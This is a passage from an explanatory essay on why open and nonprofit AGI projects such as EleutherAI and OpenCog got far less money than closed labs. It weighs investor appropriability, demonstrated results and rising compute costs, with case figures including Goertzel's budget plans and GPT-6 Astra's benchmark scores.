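BLOOM's €3 million and Anthropic's $4.1 billion are not directly comparable, because the French grant paid for computing on one project, while Anthropic's sum covers a year of experiments on many models. Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the accounts of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Ai2 similarly estimates that exploratory work can take 82% of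 a training effort. An open project may therefore be able to afford one large run but not the experiments needed to make it worthwhile.

The cost of training a company's best-known model is a poor guide to how much money a rival would need. A group that raised only that much would have to choose the right design and training text the first time, or learn them from others' published work.

### Whether the gap has widened since 2020

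In the late 2010s, Ai2's budget was about $42 million a year, and OpenAI received an average of about $34 million a year in donations. By 2024, Ai2 was spending roughly three and a half times its earlier budget. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about a thousand times the yearly donations it had received in the late 2010s, and about 234 times Ai2's latest yearly spending.

The thousandfold rise is only a rough guide because it compares donations with costs. The gap had also begun to open before 2020, since OpenAI set up a company to take investors' money in 2019. But no plausible correction would bring the two organisations back to similar budgets.

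The gap has kept growing. Anthropic's operating costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $17 billion in the first half of 2026, judging by the revenue and losses that Nolan reported. Charles Fitzgerald's comparison with the latest quarter implies that the four data-centre builders spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they expect to spend almost three times as much in 2026. Ai2's spending grew more slowly, by 31% in 2024, though that would be fast for most charities.

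Corporate spending may not keep rising at this rate. The four data-centre builders' free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and investors have become more nervous about the cost. But the four companies have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and even if they halved their spending, the gap between them and open projects would remain enormous.

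EleutherAI had no budget in 2020. It has funding now, but the gap between its budget and a leading company's has grown by billions of dollars since then.

Nobody can calculate a funding trend for the open projects as a group. The 2020 survey recorded the projects' sizes but not their budgets. There is also no yearly cost available for OpenCog Hyperon, and no value for the thousands of hours that volunteers gave to EleutherAI and BigScience. The research budgets of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are hard to separate from their parent companies' spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing that such laboratories use, but not of what they pay their researchers.

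EleutherAI could look considerably richer if its borrowed machines and volunteers' work were counted, but figures for these donations are missing. Even if the donations were worth a hypothetical $30 million a year, ten times the upper limit of its cash budget, Anthropic would still have spent nearly 300 times as much in 2025.

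## The view that investors pay for what they can own

An open project gives away the very thing an investor would normally buy a share of. Some people think this explains most of the gap in private funding. Their argument does not require investors to be foolish or hostile to AGI research:

1. A venture capital fund has to pay its own backers within a set time, usually about ten years, so its investments must pay off by then.
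2. A company earns high profits for long only if it has something that competitors cannot copy.
3. Anyone can copy openly released code and models.
4. An open project therefore cannot offer investors the return they need, and they put their money elsewhere, even if the project would do the public a great deal of good.

People who hold this view can accept that open research is valuable, but they think the value goes to users and competitors instead of to whoever paid for it. If they are right, we should expect open projects to depend on governments, charities and companies that have something else to sell. EleutherAI, BigScience and Ai2 have mostly depended on such funders.

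### Why knowledge is hard to own

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is the classic account of appropriability, or how much of an invention's profit its funder can capture. Arrow noted that knowledge is costly to produce and cheap to copy. An inventor who sells an idea to one customer may lose the market, because that customer can pass it on for almost nothing. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

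Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow gave the example of someone who discovers, after long tests, that a certain metal resists heat. The discoverer might charge manufacturers who use the metal, but another inventor who hears of the discovery may test similar metals, and no workable patent law could make that inventor pay for the hint. Products also reveal some of the ideas behind them, and employees take what they know to their next job.

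The problem is worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers. A company can profit from it only by restricting their access, which slows research. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that governments or other non-profit bodies should pay for it. Decades later, the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on American support for computing research, considered several objections to this reasoning but upheld the general presumption.

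Another economist, Richard Nelson, had made a similar case in 1959. Basic research works best when results spread freely, but a company that pays for it wants to keep the gains. Nelson thought a society relying on business for basic research would have to accept very large firms, with many technologies and near-monopolies in several markets. Such firms are more likely to find a use for an unexpected discovery. As Arrow noted, they can also bear the risk by running many projects that are each small relative to their revenue. Alphabet and Microsoft fit this description fairly well.

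Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, corrected the 1959 paper's assumption that nobody could patent basic science, describing patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. How much knowledge a company can own therefore depends partly on the law. Nelson still wanted science to stay open, since progress depends on many people trying different ideas. He had also come to dislike explanations of public research that say only that markets work poorly there. Similarly, a lack of ownership may explain why investors stay away from EleutherAI, but it cannot explain why volunteers and foundations support it.

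### A good project that makes a bad investment

In a hypothetical example, a team needs $50 million to develop a cheaper way of training AI models. Eight years later, the method could save 80 large companies $4.5 million each and 20 small ones $2 million each, or $400 million in all. The team's investors want a 20% annual return, so they need $50 million × 1.2⁸, or about $215 million, by then.

| | Open method | Closed method |
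|---|---|---|
| Companies that use it | 100 | 80 |
| Total savings | $400 million | $360 million |
| What the team sells | Support to 20 companies, at $1 million each | Licences to 80 companies, at $4 million each |
| Team's income | $20 million | $320 million |
| Investors' target | $215 million | $215 million |

The open method does more good, because the small companies would not pay $4 million for the closed one to save $2 million. But its investors would get back less than half their money, while investors in the closed method would beat their target by $105 million. To reach the target, the open team would have to collect 54% of what its users saved, even though it gave them the method for free.

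The argument is much stronger for expensive research than for cheap research. If the same research cost $4.5 million, investors would need only about $19 million back, and the open team's $20 million would be enough.

### What AGI developers say about investors

Ben Goertzel has said that rival approaches better met "the psychological needs of investors" and the business models of large corporations. In a 2025 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he said that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, already make money, and that a company that has to keep raising its profits will improve them before it pays for something different.

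Goertzel's example was a training method called predictive coding. Developers now train nearly all large networks by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts the connections together. Predictive coding lets parts of a network learn separately, so a model might keep learning between big training runs. Nobody had made it work at a very large scale. Goertzel said the big technology companies had not formed groups to try, despite promising published results, so his own organisations had assembled a team.

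He expected everyone else to adopt the method once his team showed that it worked at scale. An investor could see that as a reason not to invest, because the team would pay for the risky part and competitors with far more computers would then use the result for free.

Arrow's economic argument supports part of Goertzel's complaint about large companies. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its present models and could earn $12 billion from a new kind that replaced them. It would gain only $2 billion by switching, but a newcomer would gain the full $12 billion. Established companies may well neglect new approaches for this reason. But outside investors should be eager to back the newcomer, so Goertzel still has to explain why they did not. Perhaps they could not own enough of the result, or doubted that the approach would work.

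Peter Voss of AIGO.ai and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović put more weight on impatience. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, they argue that work aimed directly at AGI has received little funding relative to how valuable AGI would be. Academics need publications, and companies need impressive demonstrations to win their next round of funding. Early general systems would do badly on the standard tests, which measure narrow skills. Developers under pressure therefore fall into what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap", using their own ingenuity to solve a particular problem without making the system itself more intelligent.

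This complaint is about short-term thinking and applies to closed projects as much as to open ones. It also assumes that language models are very unlikely to grow into AGI. Voss and Jovanović criticised people for funding "the latest fad", but investors in language-model companies such as Anthropic have done well so far.

Investors used to say much the same. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* describes a panel on investing in general AI at a 2018 conference in Prague. The panellists agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years, and that AGI was further away than that. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that investors fund something only "when they see the end of the tunnel". Tak Lo, a partner at the start-up accelerator Zeroth.ai, liked general AI "as an intellectual, but as an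 investor not as much".

The panel wanted governments to fund the technology until it was close enough to attract private money. Some members also suggested that governments let private fund managers like themselves invest the public money. Futurism pointed out how much the panellists would gain from this. Still, they had no obvious reason to misstate how long they were willing to wait.

### Why people and companies give code away

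If nobody can own open code, programmers need some other reason to write it. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) examines their motives in four successful projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. Some programmers were fixing a problem they had met in their own jobs. Many also gained a reputation, because anyone can read open code and see who solved a problem, how hard it was and how clever the solution is. A programmer's work inside a closed product is mostly hidden. Someone may therefore work unpaid on open code in the hope of later getting a better job or money to start a company.

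There is some evidence that status in an open-source project raises a contributor's earnings. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) describes a study of 147 Apache contributors by Hann and colleagues. People who reached a high rank in the project earned 14% to 29% more, whether or not their jobs involved Apache, but the number of contributions they made mattered little. The researchers controlled for fixed differences between individuals, so differences in talent alone don't explain the result.

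Programmers keep the reputation they earn on an open-source project when they leave it. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their ability in open-source work before they raised money. Some of EleutherAI's members left to run their own company or to join large ones. Investors can therefore back people whom an open project has trained without paying for the project.

Companies have a different motive. They cannot own improvements to open code, but they can sell a complement, which is something people use with it. IBM reportedly spent more than $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001 and sold consulting to the businesses that used them. Lerner and Tirole compare this with giving away a razor to sell the blades. A company gains by releasing its code if the extra profit from the complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the code.

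That rule favours releasing products that are behind. Suppose a company earns $10 million from the third-best model on the market and expects a free release to bring in $25 million of extra cloud business. It should release the model, but a market leader that earns $10 billion from its model should not do so for the same gain. Companies do provide this kind of help, but they can stop when their position improves. Lerner and Tirole also expected it to stay limited, since each company receives only part of the benefit.

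Companies that pay for open AI software usually keep control of it. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines three widely used tools for building AI: Google's TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers, and PyTorch in the years when Meta ran it. Each host company made about 80% of the code changes that came from companies. The hosts hoped for wider use, free improvements and easier recruitment. They could also change the licence later, which worried some outside contributors.

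Drug companies are a harder case for the ownership argument. From the 1970s on, some began encouraging their scientists to do basic research, and Lerner and Tirole report that these firms got substantially more out of their research than others did. Their scientists seem to have been better at spotting promising discoveries made elsewhere, and the freedom attracted talented people. So a company can profit from research it only partly owns. But it needs its own products to make money from the knowledge, and an independent open project doesn't have any.

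### How open-source companies earn money

Open-source companies have several ways to charge customers without charging for the code itself.

| Business model | What the customer pays for | What competitors cannot easily copy |
|---|---|---|
| Support and consulting | Help from people who know the software | Skilled staff and a good name |
| Hosting | A working service on someone else's machines | Machines, reliability and existing customers |
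| Open core | Closed features built around an open product | The closed features |
| Dual licensing | Permission to use the code without the open licence's conditions | The copyright |

Investors can make money from open code, and they have backed such companies for more than twenty years. MySQL gave its database software away under an open licence and charged for a commercial one. The venture firms Accel and Benchmark led a $16 million investment in the company in 2003, and Sun Microsystems bought it for about $1 billion in 2008, well within the life of a fund. Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, went public in 1999, and IBM bought it for $34 billion twenty years later.

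These models are harder to use in a project that belongs to a community. To sell a commercial licence, a company needs the rights to all the code, so it may ask every contributor to sign an agreement. Without such agreements, a project with a thousand volunteers cannot sell a commercial licence. Contributors may also resent the arrangement. When Netscape opened part of its browser in 1998, its proposed licence would have let the company use pieces of the shared code in a closed product. The project had severe difficulties until Netscape gave up that right, as Lerner and Tirole recount.

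Another weakness of hosting is that competitors can offer the same model without paying to train it. Suppose a company spends $20 million training an open model and then sells 100 million hours of use, each of which costs it $1 in computing. It has to charge $1.20 an hour to recover the training cost. A cloud company can download the same model, charge $1.10 and make a profit. The developer may keep some customers through better service, but its investors have paid for a model that competitors also profit from.

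In October 2023 TechCrunch asked five investors about businesses built on open-source AI, and Cambridge Innovation Capital's *5 investors on the pros and cons of open source ai* reproduces their answers. Christian Noske of NGP Capital had seen few profitable companies apart from H2O.ai and a handful of firms selling infrastructure. He favoured an open core with closed interfaces and integrations around it. Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners also suggested that start-ups begin with open products and then develop closed ones to complement them.

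Dave Munichiello of GV, an investment arm of Alphabet, told TechCrunch that nearly his entire portfolio used some open-source technology, but that GV had not yet invested in companies that build models. Ian Lane of Cambridge Innovation Capital thought that customers do not care which model a product uses, so start-ups can build distinctive products on free models. These investors were happy for their companies to use open models but less eager to fund their development, as the ownership argument predicts.

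Other investors have funded open-source AI start-ups. Low (2024), in *Why Venture Firms Have Invested $2.9 Billion In Open Source AI Startups*, explains that these start-ups sell services to businesses that lack the staff, time or money to build their own AI. Eniac Ventures' *Open Source Research Findings* reports that investors disagree about when an open-source AI project should raise its Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital, so they evidently don't think openness rules a project out. A few companies have since raised billions while releasing their models' weights.

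### How safe closed models are

The ownership argument also assumes that a closed model gives investors lasting protection. Early market share seemed to support this. A survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that closed models had 80% to 90% of the market in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). But Sarah Wang, who co-wrote the survey, said OpenAI led because it had arrived first, customers thought GPT-4 was the best model, and they could easily use it through OpenAI or Microsoft. By 2024 more customers were trying open models.

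Benchmark had backed MySQL, an open-source company with a copyright to sell, but it passed up chances to invest in closed laboratories that build large models. Miles Grimshaw of Benchmark doubted that their advantage would last. He told TechCrunch, in a reply quoted in nextbigteng's *AI's Linux Moment*, that he could not foresee "the enduring outsize market share that one of them may have". He said that open models were catching up quickly, computing would get cheaper, and the knowledge was spreading.

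Grimshaw's reasoning supports the idea that investors look for something competitors cannot copy. It also shows that secrecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping an advantage. A closed laboratory can lose its lead when its engineers leave or its rivals work out the same methods, while an open company may keep its customers through good service. Since 2023, enormous spending on chips has given the leading laboratories a further advantage, because a competitor that knew all their methods would still need the chips.

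### Laboratories with nothing to sell

The Prague panel expected private investors to avoid AGI until it was close, but some invested earlier. OpenAI had no commercial product when it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. In September 2024 Reuters reported that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion. It had ten employees and planned a couple of years of research before releasing a product. These investments do not fit Voss and Jovanović's description of investors as caring only about quick products.

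People who hold the ownership view can reasonably reply that these investors bought equity, so they own part of whatever the laboratory eventually builds. Suppose an investor wants 20% a year for eight years and gives the laboratory a one-in-ten chance of success. A success must then return about 43 times the original stake to make up for the failures. A company that owned the first AGI might be worth that much, but one that sold support for a free AGI probably would not.

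Shareholders also do not have to wait for AGI. They can sell their shares to a more optimistic investor, or on the stock market once the company goes public. Anthropic's earliest backers waited between five and six years for its public offering, about as long as the Prague investors said they could accept. A fund's deadline rules out fewer projects than the panel thought, because a project can take decades as long as its investors have something to sell along the way.

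A charity like EleutherAI has no shares, so its supporters cannot sell a stake at a profit however successful its research becomes. SingularityNET's token buyers had no claim on profits either, but they could resell their tokens, which may be why Goertzel's token sale succeeded where his appeal for donations had failed. Goertzel was also setting up a network to guide future AGI with one vote per person, and he conceded in Info-Tech Research Group's interview that this would not raise money as well as one vote per token.

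The most direct evidence is a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, which Stella Biderman says she turned down to keep the group a nonprofit. The account comes from Biderman alone, and the money might never have been raised. But the venture capitalist evidently thought the group's people and research were worth paying for, and asked for a change that would let investors own the group.

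## The view that open AGI projects did not show results

When a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, the group had already released models and software that many researchers used. OpenCog, which is twelve years older, had no comparable success. Some critics think the lack of results hurt OpenCog more than the difficulty of owning open code did.

Critics hold that investors and donors pay for AGI research once they have seen a system do something new. Neural networks attracted money after they learned to recognise speech and translate languages. OpenCog's developers had some working parts and many plans. If the critics are right, an open project with an impressive demonstration should find backers, and a company with nothing to demonstrate should struggle to find them even if it offers shares.

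### The roadmap of 2011

OpenCog's roadmap set out twelve years of work, from a virtual toddler to an AI that could improve its own code.

| Period | What the developers planned |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Characters in virtual worlds with the intelligence of a toddler and simple English conversation |
| 2013–2014 | A complete "proto-AGI mind" that combines the components, controls robots and draws on a very large store of knowledge |
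| 2015–2016 | Agents that pick up language and knowledge from people; robots that work outside the laboratory |
| 2017–2018 | An artificial scientist that runs a small biology laboratory, a household robot and a virtual assistant |
| 2019–2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI", made by combining these specialists |
| 2021–2023 | A system that knows enough computer science to improve itself |

The developers wrote that the schedule would hold only if their design was at least roughly correct, and that nobody could plan precisely for a project whose various funders had their own goals. They had also put off some tasks until 2013 because they were short of staff.

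OpenCog's software went into Hanson's robots, and dozens of companies reportedly used it. But it never ran a biology laboratory by itself, and human-level AGI did not exist by the end of 2021.

Even the less ambitious engineering took far longer than planned. Under the roadmap, OpenCog was to have a large, expandable knowledge store by 2014. In 2026, Goertzel told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that his team had spent the past three years building scalable infrastructure for Hyperon and that it "now basically works". The developers were only then moving a couple of decades' worth of prototypes onto it.

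### Mahoney's review

In early 2019 Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, reviewed OpenCog's first ten years on an email list about AGI. He had asked one of its developers, Linas Vepstas, about its future and received an answer about the cost of serious equipment. Mahoney wrote that progress had been fast at first, with chatbots, virtual worlds for training agents and some robotics. He then went through the main components:

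- DeSTIN, a vision system, could recognise handwritten digits.
- MOSES produced simple programs to fit a set of examples, by a process modelled on evolution.
- RelEx analysed English sentences with hand-written rules. It broke easily, struggled with ambiguous sentences and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text.
- AtomSpace stored knowledge and was supposed to tie the other parts together. It worked poorly when spread over many computers, and the developers never finished integrating it.

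He added that DeSTIN and MOSES never got beyond toy problems. "Investors and developers lost interest," he concluded. Over the same ten years, Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon had put speech recognition, face recognition and machine translation into products that people used every day.

Mahoney did not quote any investors, so the link between the weak results and the loss of interest is his inference. His review also partly supports Goertzel. He blamed the toy problems in DeSTIN and MOSES on weak hardware, which more money would have fixed. More programmers might have fixed AtomSpace. RelEx is the clearest failure of design, because a faster computer would only have run the same brittle rules more quickly.

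Goertzel replied on the same list a week later. He agreed that OpenCog had attracted less funding and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he still thought the architecture was sound. He pointed out that neural networks had disappointed their inventors in the same two ways in the 1960s and early 1970s. When he taught them at university in the 1990s, success still looked far off.

### Doubters on LessWrong

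Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI, had been sceptical years earlier, when Goertzel was looking for donors. One said that building AGI with existing software tools was like building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. This reader thought OpenCog could succeed only if an AGI could be simple enough to write with the methods of the time and the team had the right idea of how to write it. A donor who gave each condition an independent 10% chance of being true would put the project's chance of success at 1%.

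The same critic said a promise of AGI within a decade was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence. A developer on OpenCog's Hong Kong team replied that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and that the team had explained it in many papers, with intuitive arguments, mathematics and experiments. The developer admitted this was not proof, and thought the work would probably take no more than 20 years with adequate funding. Another defender gave the ten-year target about a 12% chance and called it ambitious but not that extraordinary.

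The two sides disagreed mainly about what should count as evidence. The developers offered reasons to think the design would work, but the doubters wanted to see it working. A donor without years to study the papers could judge only a working demonstration.

Some readers did not want the project to succeed. A commenter on Goertzel's blog was glad that he lacked money because nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe, so a better demonstration would have alarmed this commenter more.

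### What $25 million was supposed to buy

Goertzel believed he was asking for very little. In a post on his blog, Goertzel (2010) worked out the smallest team that could make fast progress: ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run efficiently on many machines, five people for robots, five for virtual worlds, and eight managers and support staff. He then added up the cost:

- 33 people × $130,000 a year = about $4.3 million a year
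- with computers and an office, about $5 million a year
- $5 million × 5 years = $25 million

In a cheaper country he thought the project would cost $13 million, or $10 million if he hired more people locally.

The money was for an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with the general intelligence of a small child. Goertzel's best guess was that this would take five years, with a range of three to eight. He told a commenter that going from a toddler to an AI scientist might not take very much longer, but he did not estimate what that stage would cost.

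The plan required the staff to work on nothing else. By 2010 Goertzel's teams had implemented about 40% of the design, but they had chosen which parts to build largely to suit the customers of his company, Novamente. He argued that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. On this account, OpenCog's modest results came from contract work, and donors were wrong to treat them as a test of the design.

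This is a reasonable defence of the design, but not of the roadmap. The developers had written the schedule with their shortage of staff in mind, and said extra funding would let them go somewhat faster. They planned toddler-level characters for 2012, when Goertzel had lined up money for only a handful of full-time people. Yet he had just estimated that a well-paid team of 33 would need three to eight years to build a toddler-level AI. The roadmap's characters may have been simpler, since they were meant for video games, but the dates still look too early by Goertzel's own figures.

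Goertzel had also led a team of this size before, at his first AI company, Webmind, where 45 people worked on AGI between 1998 and 2001. At the salaries he assumed in 2010, such a team would cost almost $6 million a year. Webmind did not produce an AGI toddler, and Goertzel said that part of its value was teaching him what not to do. A donor who knew this history had reason to doubt that the project lacked only staff, although a second attempt might have gone better with much faster computers and a more developed design.

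### Where SingularityNET's money went

SingularityNET's $36 million token sale in 2017 brought in more than Goertzel had asked for. His full plan would have cost $25 million, or 69% of that amount, and the cheapest version would have cost $10 million, or 28%. Adjusting for inflation would raise both percentages by about an eighth.

The share of funding that reached AGI research is unclear. Goertzel told Shapira that the focus at SingularityNET had "largely been on building a decentralized infrastructure for AGI", meaning a network on which an AGI could run without a single owner. SingularityNET's Supervisory Council wrote of growing sums for "development and infrastructure", without separating the two. Some of that infrastructure, such as Hyperon's knowledge store, is also AGI research, so even detailed accounts might not show how much went to research.

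The sale therefore did not test the $25 million plan, because Goertzel did not spend the money on 33 people working on one design for five years. It does weaken the complaint that the funding never came. He had promised token buyers a marketplace, so building one was the honest use of their money, but he chose to make that promise. He raised the sum he wanted only by offering people something other than the research.

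### The circle of money and results

In 2010, Goertzel described his funding difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Several wealthy people had told him they would fund the work if they were confident it would succeed. They were not going to read his 900-page book, and a local AI professor would probably tell them that AGI was centuries away. He needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously, but he could not build one without the money.

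A cheap demonstration can break such a circle if a bad design would probably fail it. Suppose the donor gives OpenCog's design a 1% chance of being sound, and that sound designs pass a test half the time while unsound ones pass it 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such designs, 10 would be sound and 5 of those would pass, along with about 50 of the 990 unsound ones. A pass would therefore raise the chance from 1% to about 9%, which might justify a larger grant and a harder test. If unsound designs passed a quarter of the time, a pass would raise it only to 2%.

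An animated toddler is a poor test by this measure, because skilled programmers can script a charming character that understands very little. The toddler would also have to impress people who had already seen chatbots.

OpenCog's design makes good tests unusually hard to find. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 appeal for partners and capital, Goertzel wrote that the big gain in intelligence comes only when all the parts work together effectively. If so, a half-built system looks much like a failed one, and a funder who pays for a tenth of the design cannot expect to see a tenth of the result.

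Funders of neural networks saw signs of progress earlier. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two graphics cards made for video games. In a public contest that allowed five guesses per image, it missed the right label on about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The experiment was cheap, the judges were independent, and it was easy to see that a larger network might do better. Later language models also improved gradually as developers enlarged them, so investors could fund one step at a time.

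Goertzel's newer projects could produce evidence of this kind. OmegaClaw, an open-source agent from SingularityNET, combines an ordinary language model with Hyperon's symbolic memory, which records what the agent did and why. Its developers could run the same model on a month of connected tasks with and without the memory. Any difference in results would then be due to the memory they built rather than the language model. Researchers could test predictive coding, his alternative training method, in a similar way by training small networks of several sizes with it and with the standard method, then checking whether any advantage grows with size.

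Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw's improvements do not necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that ChatGPT did not lead the benchmarks either when it appeared. But ChatGPT won people over because millions tried it and came back. OmegaClaw is also free to download, so its developers could look at whether people try it and keep using it.

### Billions for companies without products

Goertzel accepts much of the critics' account of how funders behave. He told Shapira that under modern capitalism people invest heavily in a technology only after someone has proved it "in a very practical way". He thinks this is why AGI is late. In the 2000s he argued in talks that people could build it in ten years if they really, really tried, and he thinks they didn't start trying until language models shocked them into doing so.

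Both sides overstate how long investors wait. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes several start-ups that raised large sums in 2026 for alternatives to language models. AMI Labs, founded by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised more than $1 billion with no plans for revenue. Ineffable Intelligence, which wants AI to learn entirely from its own experience, also raised more than $1 billion and has no product. Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million to combine language models with symbolic reasoning, which is much closer to Hyperon's approach.

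Donors have taken similar risks. According to Goertzel, the Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion to an AGI programme, and its mission statement closely resembles the arguments his OpenCog colleagues made 15 to 20 years ago.

These backers did have evidence of a sort, because the founders had already produced famous results elsewhere. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence had led the work on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and beat the best specialised software. LeCun had been a leading neural network researcher for decades. The critics' view still holds if a founder's record counts as a result, but that makes the circle harder for outsiders to break. A researcher from DeepMind can raise a billion dollars to test an idea that a researcher known mainly for OpenCog would have to prove before getting funding.

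### Goertzel's prediction and GPT-6 Astra

Goertzel also predicted in 2020 that the investors' favourite approach, scaling up existing methods by training larger networks with more data and computing, would bring diminishing returns within the decade. In the 2026 appeal, he wrote that this had begun, and that over the last two generations of models ten times as much computing had produced only about twice the performance on benchmarks.

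That ratio alone does not show a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in computing doubles performance, a thousandfold increase multiplies it by eight. Each doubling costs ten times as much as the last, so returns on money diminish, but performance keeps rising as long as spending keeps growing. To show a slowdown, Goertzel would need to show that a tenfold increase once more than doubled performance, and he gave no earlier figure.

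A few months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reported Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan the moves. A model is connected to the games by software called a harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

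Most people can complete such games without special training, and the organisers had expected AI to need far more trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves Astra made with the number made by about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models, but not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that the real world often lacks.

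Goertzel's prediction that progress would stall now looks wrong, although the decade has a few years left. There is more support for his claim that scale alone would not be enough. At one reasoning-effort setting, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% without changing the model's size. Goertzel had named poor memory as a main weakness of language models. Astra also wrote itself compact, algebra-like notes with coordinates, rules and planned moves, which resemble the symbolic knowledge he wants an AGI to have.

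But OpenAI did this by adding memory features to a language model, and Astra invented the notation as it played. Goertzel expected developers to need a different architecture built around such parts. He can still count systems like Astra as hybrids, as he does with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. He calls its hundreds of thousands of lines of ordinary software "neural-symbolic hackery". Each addition he counts this way makes his prediction less different from what the large companies are already doing.

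Before Astra's release, Goertzel told Shapira that he expected AGI in 2029, give or take a few years. He called language models a valuable component, an "amazing knowledge oracle" that a different central system would consult. He also thought that training would have to change so that a model keeps learning while people use it. Astra's scores do not test this claim, because ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a model's parameters keep changing.

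The AGI Society's cautious assessment in September listed proposed tests of general intelligence going back to Alan Turing's imitation game and noted that nobody had yet tried Astra on all of them. It also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. A stronger internal model had found OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

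### What equal funding would have shown

Astra is strong evidence that language models were a good investment, but much weaker evidence about Hyperon, because nobody has spent comparable sums on it. A fair comparison would give both approaches equally able teams, the same computers and the same number of years. Instead, a small early success attracted money to neural networks, and that money paid for the chips and researchers that produced the next success. By 2026 the difference in results reflected both the quality of the ideas and more than a decade of unequal spending.

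The history of neural networks shows the risk of judging an approach too early. Transformer recounts that Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules. A funder comparing results that year would have rejected the approach that later won. The example supports Goertzel less than he suggests, though, because people forget the many neglected ideas that did not succeed.

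Comparing the approaches on small budgets is more informative. EleutherAI's volunteers trained a useful model with 20 billion parameters on borrowed machines, but they used a method that OpenAI had already paid to discover. AlexNet is better evidence, since its creators had little money and found something new. Webmind and OpenCog together had dozens of people and many years but produced no comparable result. Neural networks had produced more per dollar of early funding, so a funder in 2012 had good reason to prefer them.

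It is harder to say what larger budgets would have achieved. If Goertzel is right that the parts of his design work well only in combination, low-budget experiments will always make it look worse than it is, and a well-funded team might have got much better results than people expected. But if the problem was parts like RelEx, whose rules had to be written by hand, even a billion dollars would mostly have been spent on writing more rules.

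## The view that AGI research became too expensive for volunteers and charities

In January 2019 Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but an important discovery takes an instrument like the Hubble Space Telescope. On this view, serious research came to need equipment that no volunteer group or charity could afford. This could be true even if investors did not fear openness and OpenCog's design was not wrong.

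Governments pay for Hubble and astronomers apply for observing time, which complicates the comparison. BigScience trained BLOOM under a similar arrangement, on a French public supercomputer. A high price therefore excludes small groups only if nobody will share a large enough machine with them.

Vepstas also thought cost was only part of the explanation. He told Matt Mahoney, whose review had blamed both OpenCog's design and its weak hardware, that they seemed to be "on the same wavelength". Goertzel agreed that huge amounts of hardware were valuable, but thought Mahoney exaggerated the point and underrated what better algorithms could do.

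### When big experiments began to matter

Ilya Sutskever was one of the three researchers who trained AlexNet on two video-game cards in 2012. Five years later, as a co-founder of OpenAI, he thought research on that scale was ending. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Elon Musk, Sutskever wrote that a large cluster of computers can either run many experiments side by side or run one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95% of progress to big, fast experiments.

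Until about 2017, engineers had no good way to make hundreds of chips work together on one neural network. Google could run more experiments than a university laboratory, but its experiments were about the same size, so a laboratory with good ideas could compete. Then Facebook trained an image-recognition model on 256 chips almost 256 times as fast as on one. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times as large.

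He also thought breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait much longer. A laboratory can run 36 ten-day experiments a year, learning from each before starting the next, but only three or four that take 100 days.

Like Vepstas, Sutskever compared computers to a scientific instrument. He argued that physicists cannot discover how the universe works if their particle accelerator is too small, and that with slow computers "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". Earlier, in February 2016, he had written that AI researchers lacked key ideas and that clusters mattered less. Between the two statements, OpenAI worked on the video game Dota 2. By June 2017 each experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores, and he expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

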